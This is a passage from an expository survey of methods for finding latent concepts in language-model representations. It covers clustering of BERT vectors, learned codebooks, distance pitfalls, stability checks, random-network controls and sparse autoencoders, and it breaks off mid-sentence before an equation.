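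Some clusters are finer than the usual linguistic categories. One contains decimal numbers from percentages, such as the 9.6 in "9.6%", and its sibling contains those from sums of money, as in "9.6 billion Euros". A standard part-of-speech tagger would label them all cardinal numbers. The numbers look alike, so the difference must come from the surrounding words, which is fairly convincing evidence that BERT's vectors encode how a number is used as well as its form. Other clusters separate land animals from sea animals, or group words for the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries.

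Other names are harder to accept. Dalvi and colleagues give the name "feminine roles" to a cluster that contains "Moms", "Granny", "Aunt", "housekeeper", "Maid" and "Nanny". It also includes "housekeeping" from a sentence that praises welfare staff for uncovering an error in benefits, which they take as a sign that BERT associates the word with women. They may be right, but the name "home and childcare" would fit the same list, and the cluster would then be weak evidence about gender. They also describe what seems to be the same cluster of people's names as coming from the Arab region in one passage and as Muslim in another, though most Muslims are not Arabs. A list of words usually fits several names, and choosing between them takes further evidence, such as whether "housekeeping" is still assigned to the cluster when the sentence is plainly about a man.

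Reading clusters by hand is also slow. In *ConceptX*, Alam, Dalvi and colleagues (2022) built a platform that suggests labels from existing linguistic categories, which people then refine. This speeds up the work, but the suggestions may also influence which labels people choose.

In *Can LLMs Facilitate Interpretation of Pre-trained Language Models?* (2023), Mousi, Durrani and Dalvi used a language model to label the clusters. According to Hawasly and colleagues, Mousi's team also found that clusters often divide a grammatical class into subclasses, such as adverbs of time, manner and place.

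In *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025) had computer science students label 500 clusters from models trained on program code, and then gave the job to GPT-4o. Their early prompts left out the surrounding code, and GPT-4o mislabelled a cluster of "<" symbols as opening brackets when the programs used them to restrict a data type. The researchers added worked examples and instructions for common confusions, and reduced 1,724 raw labels to 43 by hand. When they compared the two sets of labels on 500 clusters, they judged the language models' labels to be often more consistent and more expressive than the students'.

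A consistent and expressive label can still be wrong because the labelling model, like a human annotator, is given only words and perhaps their contexts, not the hidden vectors. Its label is therefore a hypothesis about why the vectors lie close together.

### Comparing clusters with linguistic categories

To check the clusters without relying on anyone's reading of a word cloud, Dalvi and colleagues tagged all the clustered words with existing categories, such as part of speech. They counted a cluster as aligned with a category if at least 90% of its occurrences had that tag, which is 189 out of 210 in a cluster of average size. They could run this test on all 1,000 clusters and on every layer.

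In the final layer, 30% of the clusters aligned with a part of speech, 23% with a pattern of capital letters, and 10% or less with any other type of category. When the researchers merged the part-of-speech tags into nine coarse ones, the figure rose from 30% to 50%. They conclude that BERT has learned the coarser categories and doesn't strictly follow the finer ones. Merging tags can only raise the score, since a cluster in which 90% of the words are past-tense verbs is also one in which at least 90% are verbs, so the informative part is the size of the rise. It means that about 200 clusters must mix fine categories that belong to the same coarse one, such as singular and plural nouns. Some of these mixtures are sensible, like a cluster of foods and plants that includes both singular and plural words. The part-of-speech tags came from a classifier built on BERT, which may have made them match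 BERT's clusters a little more closely than human tags would have.

The other half of the clusters match no part of speech, even at the coarse level. Some fit other categories, and some have a clear pattern that none of the categories covers, such as compound words. The researchers could find no pattern in others, and suggest that BERT may group words by relations that people can't comprehend. That is possible, but an algorithm that has to put every vector in a cluster will also produce some clusters of leftovers.

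Comparing the layers shows roughly how the vectors change as BERT processes a sentence. Clusters of words that share a string of letters are most common before the first layer and become steadily rarer. Clusters based on suffixes peak in the lower-middle layers, and those based on part of speech and other grammatical categories are most common in the middle and upper layers. Matches with WordNet, a dictionary that organises words by meaning, are strongest near the bottom and weaken after the middle. Clusters of words that open a sentence appear only in the last layers, which surprised Dalvi and colleagues because BERT receives each word's position at the start of processing.

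Sajjad and colleagues automated the comparison and applied it to seven models. They report similar trends across the layers, and these overall rates of alignment:

| Model | Clusters aligned with some category |
|---|---|
| XLNet | 43.6% |
| BERT (cased) | 47.2% |
| RoBERTa | 50.1% |
| BERT (uncased) | 50.4% |
| ALBERT | 51.6% |
| Multilingual BERT | 66.0% |
| XLM-RoBERTa | 72.4% |

The two multilingual models have much higher alignment rates than the others. Sajjad and colleagues suggest that training on many languages makes a model learn more linguistic properties, but their own breakdown points to spelling as an explanation. A multilingual model has to cover many languages with one vocabulary, so it cuts words into smaller fragments, and many of its clusters consist of words that share a fragment. Shared endings alone account for up to a quarter of the clusters in XLM-RoBERTa, compared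 with 1% in cased BERT. A high alignment rate can therefore mean that a model's vectors are organised around spelling.

Alignment also doesn't track how well a model performs. XLNet does better than BERT on GLUE, a standard set of language-understanding tests, but aligns less with the linguistic categories. If the clusters captured what makes a model good at its task, we would expect alignment and performance to rise together, at least loosely. Sajjad and colleagues caution that the models differ in many ways, so only more controlled experiments could settle the matter.

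### Cheaper ways to cluster

Hierarchical clustering doesn't scale, because it compares every vector with every other. For 210,000 vectors that is about 22 billion pairs, and Dalvi and colleagues estimate that 200,000 vectors need roughly 400 gigabytes of memory. Ten times as many vectors would need a hundred times as much memory, which is why they filtered their five million words so heavily.

Dalvi and colleagues also had trouble placing new words in existing clusters. Choosing the cluster with the nearest centroid often gave the wrong one because the clusters had irregular shapes. A long thin cluster, for example, can have members that lie closer to a neighbour's centroid than to their own. They trained a classifier on the clusters instead, and 75% of its assignments were correct on held-out data. To get more reliable assignments, they kept only those in which the classifier was at least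 97% confident, and so labelled nearly a million further occurrences from two million sentences. Words below that threshold got no concept, which is fine for building a dataset but makes it harder to explain a prediction about one of those words.

K-means clustering avoids both difficulties. It starts with *K* provisional centroids, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centroid to the average of its vectors, and repeats the last two steps until the assignments stop changing. Take the points 0, 1, 5 and 7 again, with provisional centroids at 0 and 1. The first point is assigned to the centroid at 0 and the other three to the centroid at 1, so the centroids move to 0 and 4.33. The point at 1 is now closer to the centroid at 0, so it joins that cluster. The centroids move to 0.5 and 6, and the procedure stops with the same two clusters that Ward's criterion found. On real data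 it can stop at a poor solution, so researchers usually run it from several starting positions and keep the best result.

K-means compares vectors only with centroids. With 906,000 vectors and 600 clusters, it makes about 540 million comparisons per round, against 410 billion for all pairs of vectors. New words are easy to place because each K-means cluster is the set of vectors nearest to its centroid. However, K-means can't produce the irregular cluster shapes that Dalvi and colleagues encountered, even if the model's vectors form them.

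Hawasly and colleagues compared the two methods, along with a compromise called the leaders algorithm. The algorithm makes a single pass through the data, groups vectors that lie within a chosen distance of one another, and replaces each group with its average. Hierarchical clustering then runs on the averages. A distance of 1.5 would reduce the toy points to 0.5, 5 and 7. The outcome depends on the chosen distance and the order of the vectors.

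To score the results, they combined alignment, at their 95% threshold, with coverage, which is the share of categories that at least one cluster matches. Coverage guards against a clustering that finds plural nouns a hundred times over and misses everything else. These are the results for part-of-speech tags in the final layer of BERT, when each method used as much data as it could handle within 500 gigabytes of memory:

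| Method | Words clustered | Alignment | Coverage | Processor time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | 245,000 | 47.8% | 60.0% | 13.8 hours | 450 GB |
| Leaders | 906,000 | 62.0% | 71.1% | 14.2 hours | 421 GB |
| K-means | 906,000 | 68.3% | 75.5% | 9.0 hours | 14 GB |

(The times and memory figures are averages over the last three layers, and the time for leaders leaves out the search for a suitable distance.)

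Part of K-means' advantage comes from its additional data. When all three methods had the same 245,000 words, coverage was identical at 60%, but K-means still had higher alignment, at 60.2% against 47.8%. Switching to the method that needs less computation therefore seems to lose little, at least by this measure.

These percentages aren't comparable to the 30% that Dalvi and colleagues found, because Hawasly and colleagues first fine-tuned BERT to predict parts of speech, which pulls its vectors into groups that match those tags. They did this to give the methods a known structure to recover. For Llama 2, which they did not fine-tune, alignment at one of the later layers was only 27.5%.

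Because K-means takes less computation than hierarchical clustering, Hawasly and colleagues could also use it to cluster phrases of two to five words. In a BERT model fine-tuned on film reviews, K-means found many more phrases than hierarchical clustering did, and some of its clusters consisted of clearly positive or clearly negative expressions. For a review like "the ending moved me", a phrase is a more natural unit than a single word. Hawasly and colleagues present these results as preliminary.

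### Learned codebooks

The newest methods train a small additional network to do the grouping. In VQLC, the method of *Vector Quantized Latent Concepts*, Yu and colleagues keep the language model fixed and learn a codebook, a list of *K* vectors called codes. An encoder makes a modest adjustment to a hidden representation *h* and produces a vector *z*. The method assigns *z* to the nearest code by squared distance:

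$$j^{*}=\arg\min_j \lVert z-e_j\rVert^2$$

A decoder then tries to reconstruct *h* from the chosen code alone. Since thousands of different words have to pass through the same few codes, the reconstruction can only work well if each code stands for vectors that are much alike. Training minimises this loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lVert h-\hat h\rVert^2+0.25\,\lVert z-e_{j^{*}}\rVert^2$$

The first term is the error of the reconstruction *ĥ*. The second keeps the encoder's output close to its code and updates only the encoder during training.

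Suppose the codes are 0.5 and 6, the hidden representation is 5, and the encoder and decoder leave their inputs unchanged. The squared distances from 5 to the codes are 20.25 and 1, so the method picks 6 and reconstructs the 5 as a 6. The loss is 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.25. In this simplified case, the reconstruction error is the squared distance from each vector to its centroid, which is what K-means minimises. VQLC can therefore be seen as K-means with a learned adjustment before and after.

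A separate rule moves each code towards a running average of the encoder outputs assigned to it. The average changes slowly because every update keeps 99% of the old total. If a code goes unused for too long, the method restarts it at one of the outputs that the existing codes fit worst. After training, Yu and colleagues run the data through once more and average the encoder outputs assigned to each code. This average is the concept's vector, and the words assigned to the code are the concept's description. Because the encoder adjusts the representations before they are averaged, the concept vectors don't lie in quite the same space as the model's own hidden representations.

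Yu and colleagues measured the time and memory needed to cluster vectors from film reviews, using Qwen2.5-3B, a decoder model whose vectors each contain 2,048 numbers. As the number of vectors rose from 10,000 to 500,000, VQLC's running time rose from about one minute to nine, and K-means' running time rose from one minute to seven. Hierarchical clustering took three and a half hours for 100,000 vectors. It used 229 gigabytes of memory for 200,000 and failed beyond that.

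At 500,000 vectors, VQLC used 2.5 gigabytes of memory and K-means used 17.5. VQLC's memory use stays nearly flat because it processes the data in small batches, which this version of K-means did not do. K-means also has batch versions, so the difference may be due more to the implementation than to codebooks. The figures for VQLC and K-means are for graphics memory and those for hierarchical clustering are for ordinary memory, but this hardly matters given the size of the gap. Computing requirements alone give little reason to prefer VQLC to K-means. The case for VQLC depends on the quality of its concepts, which Yu and colleagues tested partly by removing them from the model's representations.

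In *Cross-Layer Discrete Concept Discovery for Interpreting Language Models*, Garg, Yu and colleagues (2025) use a codebook to connect two layers. Their method, CLVQ-VAE, assigns a code to a vector from a lower layer, such as layer 8 of BERT, and uses it to try to predict the vectors of a higher layer, such as layer 12. They reason that each layer adds to the output of earlier layers, so much of the same information is repeated across layers, and a code that links two layers should capture it once.

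The encoder mixes the original vector *x* with a transformed version of it:

$$z=(1-\alpha)\,x+\alpha\,\mathrm{LN}(Wx+b)$$

LN rescales the numbers to a standard range. The weight *α* is learned but can't exceed one half, so at least half of the mixture is always the original vector. During training, the method picks a code at random from the nearest five, with probabilities that shrink as the squared distance grows. If there were only two codes to choose from, at squared distances of 1 and 2, it would pick the nearer one 73% of the time. Picking at random keeps more of the codes in use. The loss has the same form as VQLC's, except that the first term is the error in predicting the higher layer and the second has a weight of 0.1.

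CLVQ-VAE takes in BERT's layer 8 representations and predicts those at layer 12, but this doesn't establish how BERT gets from one to the other. The prediction comes from a separate six-layer transformer decoder that Garg and colleagues trained. BERT covers the same distance in four layers with different weights, and may well do it differently. The decoder also receives the encoder's outputs from before the codes replaced them. Garg and colleagues include these so that the codes can represent high-level concepts while the details travel separately. An accurate prediction of layer 12 therefore doesn't show that the codes contain the information that layer 12 depends on, because the decoder could have taken it from the encoder's original outputs. Garg and colleagues also examine a version in which the decoder gets only the codes, which is more informative on this question.

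From NETtalk to the codebooks, these methods describe how vectors are arranged, and people can recognise much of what the better ones find. Sajjad and colleagues describe their study as being about what the representations encode, not how a model uses it. None of the methods takes the model's output as an input. So if someone swapped the two weight vectors in the output layer of a fine-tuned BERT, making it call every positive review negative and vice versa, all of these methods would still return the same clusters with the same names.

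## How far the clusters depend on the method

To cluster hidden representations, a researcher has to choose a distance measure, an algorithm, a number of clusters and a collection of texts. Suppose one set of choices groups "moved" in the film review with "touched" and "stirred", and another groups it with "shifted" and "relocated". The grouping would then depend partly on the procedure, and it would be hard to present either group as the concept the model used. A group that appears under many different choices more likely reflects something in the model.

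### Distance and the dominant dimensions

A classifier might use only the second coordinate of a classification vector and call a review positive when that coordinate is above zero. It would label A = (100, 1) and B = (104, 1) positive and C = (100, −1) negative. But the squared distance from A to B is 4² = 16, while from A to C it is only 2² = 4, so an algorithm that makes two clusters by squared distance will put A with C and leave B on its own. The first coordinate has no effect on the label, but it determines the clusters because it varies more.

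Researchers also compare vectors by cosine similarity, the dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The similarity of A and C is 0.9998, and all three pairs score above 0.999, because the large first coordinate makes every vector point in nearly the same direction. Hidden representations often point in similar directions too, which is called anisotropy. Researchers usually measure it by the average cosine similarity between the representations of randomly chosen words.

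Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced anisotropy to a few dimensions. Cosine similarity is a sum with one term per dimension,

$$\cos(u,v)=\sum_i \frac{u_i v_i}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert}$$

so they could average each term over 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia. In BERT's layer 11, the average similarity was 0.51, and a single dimension out of 768 contributed 88% of it. In layer 11 of XLNet, the average was 0.98 and one dimension contributed more than 99%. They also tested word2vec and GloVe, older models that give a word the same vector in every sentence. Their averages were 0.13 or less, and no dimension contributed more than 11%.

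In BERT's layer 11, one dimension largely determined which words counted as similar. Timkey and van Schijndel removed that dimension and compared the similarities before and after. The similarities in the remaining 767 dimensions explained less than 5% of the variation in the original ones. This rules out the possibility that the dimension was large but constant, which would have raised every similarity without changing which pairs were most alike. They call dimensions that dominate similarity in this way "rogue dimensions", and found that they respond strongly to full stops or to the first position in the input.

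They then set one dimension at a time to zero and measured how much the model's predicted word probabilities changed. In the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, removing the rogue dimensions, which dominate similarity, hardly affected the predictions. Rogue dimensions often had more effect than ordinary ones, so the model does use them, but they had less effect than their share of the similarity would suggest. This mismatch was milder in BERT.

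This objection is fairly weak for the BERT clusters in the previous section. Ward clustering and K-means use squared distance, in which a constant offset cancels out. Timkey and van Schijndel also repeated their test with Euclidean distance. In BERT's final layer, whose clusters Dalvi and colleagues had people annotate, the distances left after removing the most variable dimension explained 99% of the variation in the original distances. The figure was only 43% in layer 11, so clusters from that layer are less secure. The problem was worse in layer 9 of GPT-2, where the distances left after removing the three most variable dimensions explained 0.2% of the variation. Anyone clustering a decoder model's raw vectors should therefore check whether a few dimensions dominate the distances.

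The simplest remedy is standardisation, which subtracts the mean from each dimension and divides by its standard deviation. In nearly all layers, it brought the models' word similarities closer to human judgments. That makes the clusters more plausible, but people's judgments aren't evidence about what the model uses. Standardising the three toy vectors puts A as far from B as from C (a squared distance of 4.5 each). The first coordinate no longer dominates the distances, but the second isn't given more weight, even though the classifier uses only the second. To weight the coordinates correctly, a researcher would have to know which ones the classifier uses, and that is part of what the clusters were meant to explain.

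### The number of clusters and the algorithm

There are two standard ways to choose *K*, the number of clusters. In the elbow method, researchers plot the total squared distance within clusters against *K* and look for a bend, after which extra clusters bring little improvement. The silhouette method scores each point by

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance to the rest of its own cluster and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other cluster. If the clusters are {0, 1} and {5, 7}, the point at 1 has *a* = 1 and *b* = 5, which gives a score of 0.8. Researchers choose the *K* with the highest average score.

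Sajjad and colleagues found both methods unreliable on BERT. The total distance kept falling as *K* rose, with no clear bend. The silhouette score was best at *K* = 10, which would have put an average of 25,000 occurrences in each cluster. They tried values of *K* from 200 to 1,600 before settling on 1,000, which they acknowledge may not be the best choice. Neither method supports the idea that BERT's vectors fall naturally into about a thousand groups.

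Agreement with linguistic categories can't show which clustering is best, because it tends to rise as clusters shrink. If every occurrence of a word had its own cluster, agreement would be perfect, but the clusters would explain nothing. Sajjad and colleagues give the example of a cluster that contains only "good" and "great". It counts as a match for "adjective", but they consider the high scores that result from such matches wrong.

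The choice of *K* matters less with Ward's method than with K-means, because a smaller *K* only merges clusters that a larger *K* keeps apart. K-means clusters don't nest in this way, so changing *K* can redraw all the boundaries. With Ward's method, "touched" and "stirred" might form their own cluster at a high *K* and belong to a broader cluster of emotional verbs at a lower one. Both descriptions can be true of the vectors, but as explanations of a decision they lead to different predictions. If the relevant concept is "emotional verb", replacing "moved" with "angered" should leave the label unchanged, but the narrower concept gives no reason to expect that.

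The clusters also depend on the algorithm. Dalvi and colleagues considered other rules for merging clusters, partly to save memory, but noted that each makes its own assumptions about the shape of the space and the amount of noise. One of these rules is single linkage, which merges the two clusters whose closest members are nearest to each other. Given the points 0, 2, 5 and 9, single linkage joins 0 and 2 and then adds 5, leaving {0, 2, 5} and {9}. Ward's method also joins 0 and 2, but then joins 5 and 9 because that merge adds the least to the within-cluster sum of squares, leaving {0, 2} and {5, 9}.

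Jon Kleinberg proved in *An Impossibility Theorem for Clustering* (2002) that no algorithm can have every property that people might reasonably want. He considered any procedure that takes the distances between points and returns a grouping, and set three conditions:

- Scale invariance: multiplying all the distances by the same positive number does not change the groups.
- Richness: every possible grouping is the result for some set of distances.
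- Consistency: moving points in the same group closer together, and points in different groups further apart, does not change the groups.

No clustering procedure can satisfy scale invariance, richness and consistency together. With only two points, the first two conditions already conflict. Rescaling can turn the distance between the points into any other distance, so a scale-invariant procedure must either always join them or always separate them. Richness requires both groupings to be possible. With more points, the proof also needs consistency.

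Fixing *K* at 1,000 gives up richness, because the algorithm returns 1,000 clusters whether the vectors form a thousand clumps, ten or none. But the theorem doesn't make all clusters arbitrary. Consistency is a debatable requirement, because if the points of one cluster draw together into two tight clumps, the procedure must still treat them as one cluster, though most people would now see two. Most algorithms also find the same groups when the groups are far apart.

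How much the clusters of a real model change is therefore a question for experiments. A simple measure is to go through all pairs of points and count how often two clusterings agree on whether to put the pair together. On the points 0, 2, 5 and 9, Ward's method and single linkage agree about three pairs out of six. (With a thousand clusters, almost every pair is apart in both clusterings, so researchers correct the score for chance agreement.)

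Ward's method has no random starting point, so running it again on the same vectors gives the same clusters, apart from ties. K-means and learned codebooks start from random values, so their clusters may change between runs. Sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each vector as a sum of a few learned directions, also start from random values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which they were highly sensitive to their starting weights and settings. The best evidence for stability is still NETtalk, where three separately trained networks produced nearly the same hierarchy. However, that hierarchy grouped 79 averages, which are much steadier than the 210,000 individual vectors in the BERT study.

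### A change of texts

The same BERT neuron can appear to stand for quite different things depending on which sentences a researcher looks at. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, took the final classification vectors of about 625,000 sentences from four collections. Each vector has 768 numbers, which they call neurons. For a given neuron, they looked at the ten sentences in each collection with the highest values.

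The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 asked about the meaning of songs. The top sentences from Wikipedia mostly began with a date and described historical events, while those from novels were about people taking something out of a pocket or briefcase. Someone who had used only the Quora questions could have made a convincing case that the neuron responds to the meaning of songs.

To see how common this was, six annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences had the highest values or were chosen at random. Both annotators of a set found a pattern for 80% of neurons, 82% of random directions and 14% of random sets. This suggests that a neuron isn't special just because its top sentences seem to share a pattern. Across the four collections, each neuron had 2.5 different patterns on average.

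Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the annotators, some of whom found patterns far more readily than others. They attribute the rest to how the vectors are arranged. The collections occupy regions of BERT's space that are separate enough for a linear classifier to tell most of them apart with high accuracy. Within each region, similar sentences lie close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbours and share a topic.

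The experiment tested neurons and directions, so it doesn't refute clustering. It favours clustering in one respect. Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish global concepts, which become more common along a direction throughout the space, from local concepts, which exist only as clusters. A method that searches only for directions would miss local concepts.

But if different kinds of text occupy different regions, clusters made from one kind may fit another badly. A thousand clusters of news vocabulary will divide up the region where news falls. "Moved" in a film review could still be assigned to one of them, but perhaps only because every vector has a nearest cluster. The LACOAT method avoids most of this problem by clustering the training examples of the task itself. Its clusters can still reflect peculiarities of that dataset, and they may say little about a review written in a different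 style. People would probably also find a theme in word clouds made from some random groups of words, so the 87% of BERT clusters that annotators called meaningful needs a baseline like the random sets.

More varied text should help. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) studies neurons that promote one specific next word, and argues that these may escape the illusion because they should behave the same way in any context. Its examples for each neuron also come from at least two parts of a mixed collection. It acknowledges that the illusion could return if a neuron responded most strongly in only one type of text. Varied text would also help with clusters, because a concept whose members come from news, novels and reviews is less likely to be a quirk of one kind of text.

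### When a method must find the right concepts

A stable result can still be the wrong one, since a method may divide the space in the same misleading way every time. Leemann, Kirchhof and colleagues (2022), in *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?*, ask for a stronger guarantee. Suppose that known components generated the data, such as the wingspan and beak length of birds in a set of pictures. A method identifies them if it provably recovers each component separately, apart from their order and scale. In symbols, if *z* lists the components and the model's vector is *e* = *Dz*, the method must find a matrix *M* such that

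$$Me = PSz$$

where *P* reorders the components and *S* rescales them.

Their example of why this matters is an image classifier that mistook a traffic light at night for a jack-o'-lantern. Most pictures of jack-o'-lanterns have dark backgrounds, and the classifier had learned to rely on the darkness. An explanation that mixed darkness with another concept would hide this mistake.

Leemann and colleagues show that two classical methods offer the guarantee under strict conditions. Principal component analysis finds directions at right angles along which the data are uncorrelated. It recovers the true components if they are uncorrelated, have unequal variances, and lie at right angles in the model's space. Independent component analysis does not require right angles, but the components must be statistically independent, and at most one may have a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. The last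 condition is needed because two independent Gaussian components with equal variance form a round cloud of points that looks the same from every angle, so no amount of data is enough to identify which pair of axes produced it.

Real concepts are seldom independent. Jack-o'-lanterns, for example, tend to appear in dark images. Leemann and colleagues therefore prove results for dependent components, but these rely on assumptions about how images are made. One condition is that each component affects its own set of pixels, as when one controls a bird's wings and another its head. Text doesn't seem to divide up this way. In a film review, the word "moved" can convey past tense, emotion and approval of the film, and changing any of these may mean changing the same word.

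The theorems are about directions in image models, and they don't cover Ward's method or K-means on text. They also assume exactly as many components as the vector has dimensions. So they neither support nor refute latent concepts in BERT. But they show how much a researcher must assume, even in a simplified setting, to guarantee that a method without labels finds the right concepts.

Korznikov and colleagues demonstrate the practical risk with artificial data. They built vectors of 100 numbers, each combining a few of 3,200 known directions, and trained four types of sparse autoencoder to reconstruct them. When some directions were much more common than others, as is typical of real models, all four types reproduced about 71% of the variation. But three of them found only 7% to 9% of the true directions, nearly all among the most common, and the best found 43%. Codebook methods such as VQLC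 also learn by reconstructing vectors, so a low reconstruction error isn't enough to show that their codes match distinctions the model makes.

### Networks that have learned nothing

If the same clusters appear in a much simpler model or an untrained one, they can't be evidence of what the trained network learned to do.

Timkey and van Schijndel note that earlier research found natural classes of meaning in static word vectors, so a cluster of German towns in BERT doesn't show that BERT uses context. BERT's own embedding layer is similar to a static model because it assigns vectors to tokens before any attention takes place. Sajjad and colleagues found strong matches with WordNet already in that layer, so much of the dictionary-like grouping is present before the network has processed the sentence. The split between percentages and sums of money is better evidence of processing, because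 a static model couldn't make it.

The stricter control is a network with random weights. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied it to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They made random-weight versions of each model they used from Pythia, a family of decoder models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, then trained autoencoders on vectors from both the trained and the random networks. A language model described what each learned feature responded to and used the description to judge whether the right words were marked in new examples.

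In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random networks overlapped. The gap was wider in the smaller models, which fits an earlier study in which researchers could tell trained and random networks apart in a single-layer model. In a further control, every occurrence of a word got a new random vector, and the scores fell almost to chance.

Autoencoders probably find easily described features in random networks because a word still starts with the same vector each time, and the layers may preserve much of the structure in their input. A feature can then respond to one particular word, which makes it easy to describe. In the later layers of trained models, features responded to a wider range of words, while those in random networks stayed tied to one or a few, but the scores missed this difference. Heap and colleagues don't rule out that autoencoders find more in trained models,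 but they argue that high average scores don't prove it.

Korznikov and colleagues used a trained language model and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. Autoencoders whose components stayed at or near their random starting values scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones, and did about as well when used to edit facts in the model. Descriptions can therefore be readable even when much of either the network or the autoencoder is random.

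The same test would be easy to run on clusters, but Sajjad and colleagues don't include it. Chance alone can't explain their results. Even if half of all words were nouns, a random group of 25 different words would contain at least 23 nouns only about once in 100,000 draws. But we don't know how much of the agreement depends on BERT's training. Clusters based on spelling would probably appear in an untrained BERT, since words that share a fragment start with partly the same vectors. The split between percentages and money might too, because even random attention mixes some of the neighbouring "%" or "Euros" into a number's vector. If so, BERT's vectors would still encode how a number is used, but the clusters would not show that BERT had learned to represent it.

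### What the robustness checks cover

Researchers who use clustering can reply that their main findings hold up when the settings change. Sajjad and colleagues repeated their comparison with linguistic categories using 600 clusters instead of 1,000, and they also tested a second sample from the same news collection, with a different vocabulary. Both times, the trends across layers stayed largely the same. The second sample gave slightly different results for the two word lists, WordNet and the psychological dictionary LIWC. Sajjad and colleagues attributed this to the sample's many proper names.

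This is good support for the claims about layers, but changing from 1,000 clusters to 600 is a mild test. On the same vectors, Ward's method reduces 1,000 clusters to 600 by making 400 more merges, so at least 200 of the 600 must be unchanged, and the rest are combinations of old ones. The second sample is a stronger test, but it also consists of news. Neither check changes the distance measure or the algorithm. Hawasly and colleagues did compare algorithms and found identical coverage when the data were the same.

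All these checks compare totals, such as how many clusters in a layer match a part of speech. The totals could stay the same even if the clusters had quite different members. That hardly matters for a survey of what each layer encodes, but an explanation of the film review's label would depend on one cluster. To test that explanation, a researcher could cluster many different samples of text, each including this review, and count how often "moved" is in the same cluster as "touched" and "stirred".

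## Clusters compared with sparse features and curved structures

Ward's method, K-means and the codebooks are all forms of hard clustering, which puts each vector in exactly one group. But a word can have several properties at once. In a film review that complains, "Even the Alps look dull," the word "Alps" is a plural noun, a place name and part of a negative remark. An explanation based on its cluster leaves out the complaint if "Alps" is grouped with other place names, or the place if it is grouped with words from negative reviews.

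A cluster can have several labels, as the cluster of German footballers' names does, but only if nearly all its members share all the labeled properties. If ten yes-or-no properties occurred in every combination, clustering would need 2¹⁰ = 1,024 clusters to represent them, about as many as Dalvi and colleagues used for a whole layer of BERT. A method that can list several concepts for one vector would need only ten concepts.

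### One formula for several methods

Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023), in *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, showed that several ways of extracting concepts solve the same problem under different restrictions. They worked with image models, but the formula applies to any set of vectors. Stack the hidden representations as the rows of a matrix *A*, and look for two matrices whose product comes close to it:

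$$A \approx UV$$

Each row of *V* is a concept's vector, and each row of *U* gives the amount of every concept in one hidden representation. All the methods try to make the total squared difference between *A* and *UV* small, but they differ in what they allow the matrices to contain:

- K-means allows a single 1 in each row of *U* and zeros elsewhere, so it replaces every vector with a centroid.
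- Principal component analysis allows any amounts but requires the concept vectors to be at right angles.
- Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) allows several concepts at once but no negative numbers in either matrix, so concepts can add up but never cancel.
- A sparse autoencoder computes *U* from *A* with a small network and allows only a few non-zero entries in each row.

Let (4, 0) be the vector of a place name in a neutral sentence, (0, 3) that of an ordinary word in a negative remark, and (4, 3) that of "Alps" in the complaint. With two clusters, the best K-means solution puts the two place names together, because they are closest, and gives them the centroid (4, 1.5). "Alps" and the neutral place name then have the same reconstruction, and the difference between them is gone. NMF can use the same number of concepts and lose nothing:

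$$(4,3) = 1\cdot(4,0) + 1\cdot(0,3)$$

A third cluster would also remove the error, but the list of clusters would not record that the third combines the other two.

Hard clustering has advantages too. Fel and colleagues compared three of the methods on images from ten classes. These are the results for ResNet50, a standard image classifier:

| Method | Reconstruction error | Sparsity of *U* (higher is sparser) | Change in concepts between data subsets |
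|---|---|---|---|
| Principal components | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 |
| NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 |
| K-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 |

K-means had the largest error, but its concepts varied least across different parts of the data. A centroid also tends to lie near vectors that the network produces, whereas principal components can add up to vectors that it would never produce. Fel and colleagues favour NMF as a compromise, but it requires vectors with no negative numbers, and BERT's hidden representations contain many. For language models, the main alternative to clustering is the sparse autoencoder.

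### Why a network might store features as directions

The usual argument for sparse autoencoders starts from superposition, the idea that a network can store more features than its vectors have dimensions. Nelson Elhage and colleagues demonstrated it with small artificial networks in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). Such a network receives a list *x* of *n* feature values, most of them zero, compresses it into a vector *h* of only *m* numbers, and tries to recover the list:

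$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\top}h + b)$$

Each column of *W* is the direction that the network assigns to one feature. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart, such as (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. Suppose only the first feature is present, with strength 1, and *b* is zero. The vector is then (1, 0), and its dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. ReLU turns the negative ones into zeros, so the network recovers the list perfectly. If the second feature is also present with strength 1, the vector is (0.5, 0.87), and the network outputs 0.5, 0.5 and 0. It identifies the right features but halves their strengths. This error, called interference, does little harm as long as features rarely occur together.

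When features are common, the toy networks represent only the most important ones, each in its own dimension. As features become rarer, the networks represent more of them. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the resulting directions as nearly orthogonal, meaning they are close to right angles to each other and interfere only slightly. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) distinguishes a partial phase, in which the directions overlap but the network still leaves out some features, from a full phase, in which it represents them all.

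If language models work this way, the vector of "Alps" is a sum of several directions, and clustering groups such sums without separating them into their directions. The centroid of a cluster would then keep whatever most members share and average out the rest. But the toy networks had independent features because the researchers built them that way. Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that real networks have such features too.

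### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder turns a hidden representation *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *z*, most of them zero, and then rebuilds *x* from that list. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, give the equations as

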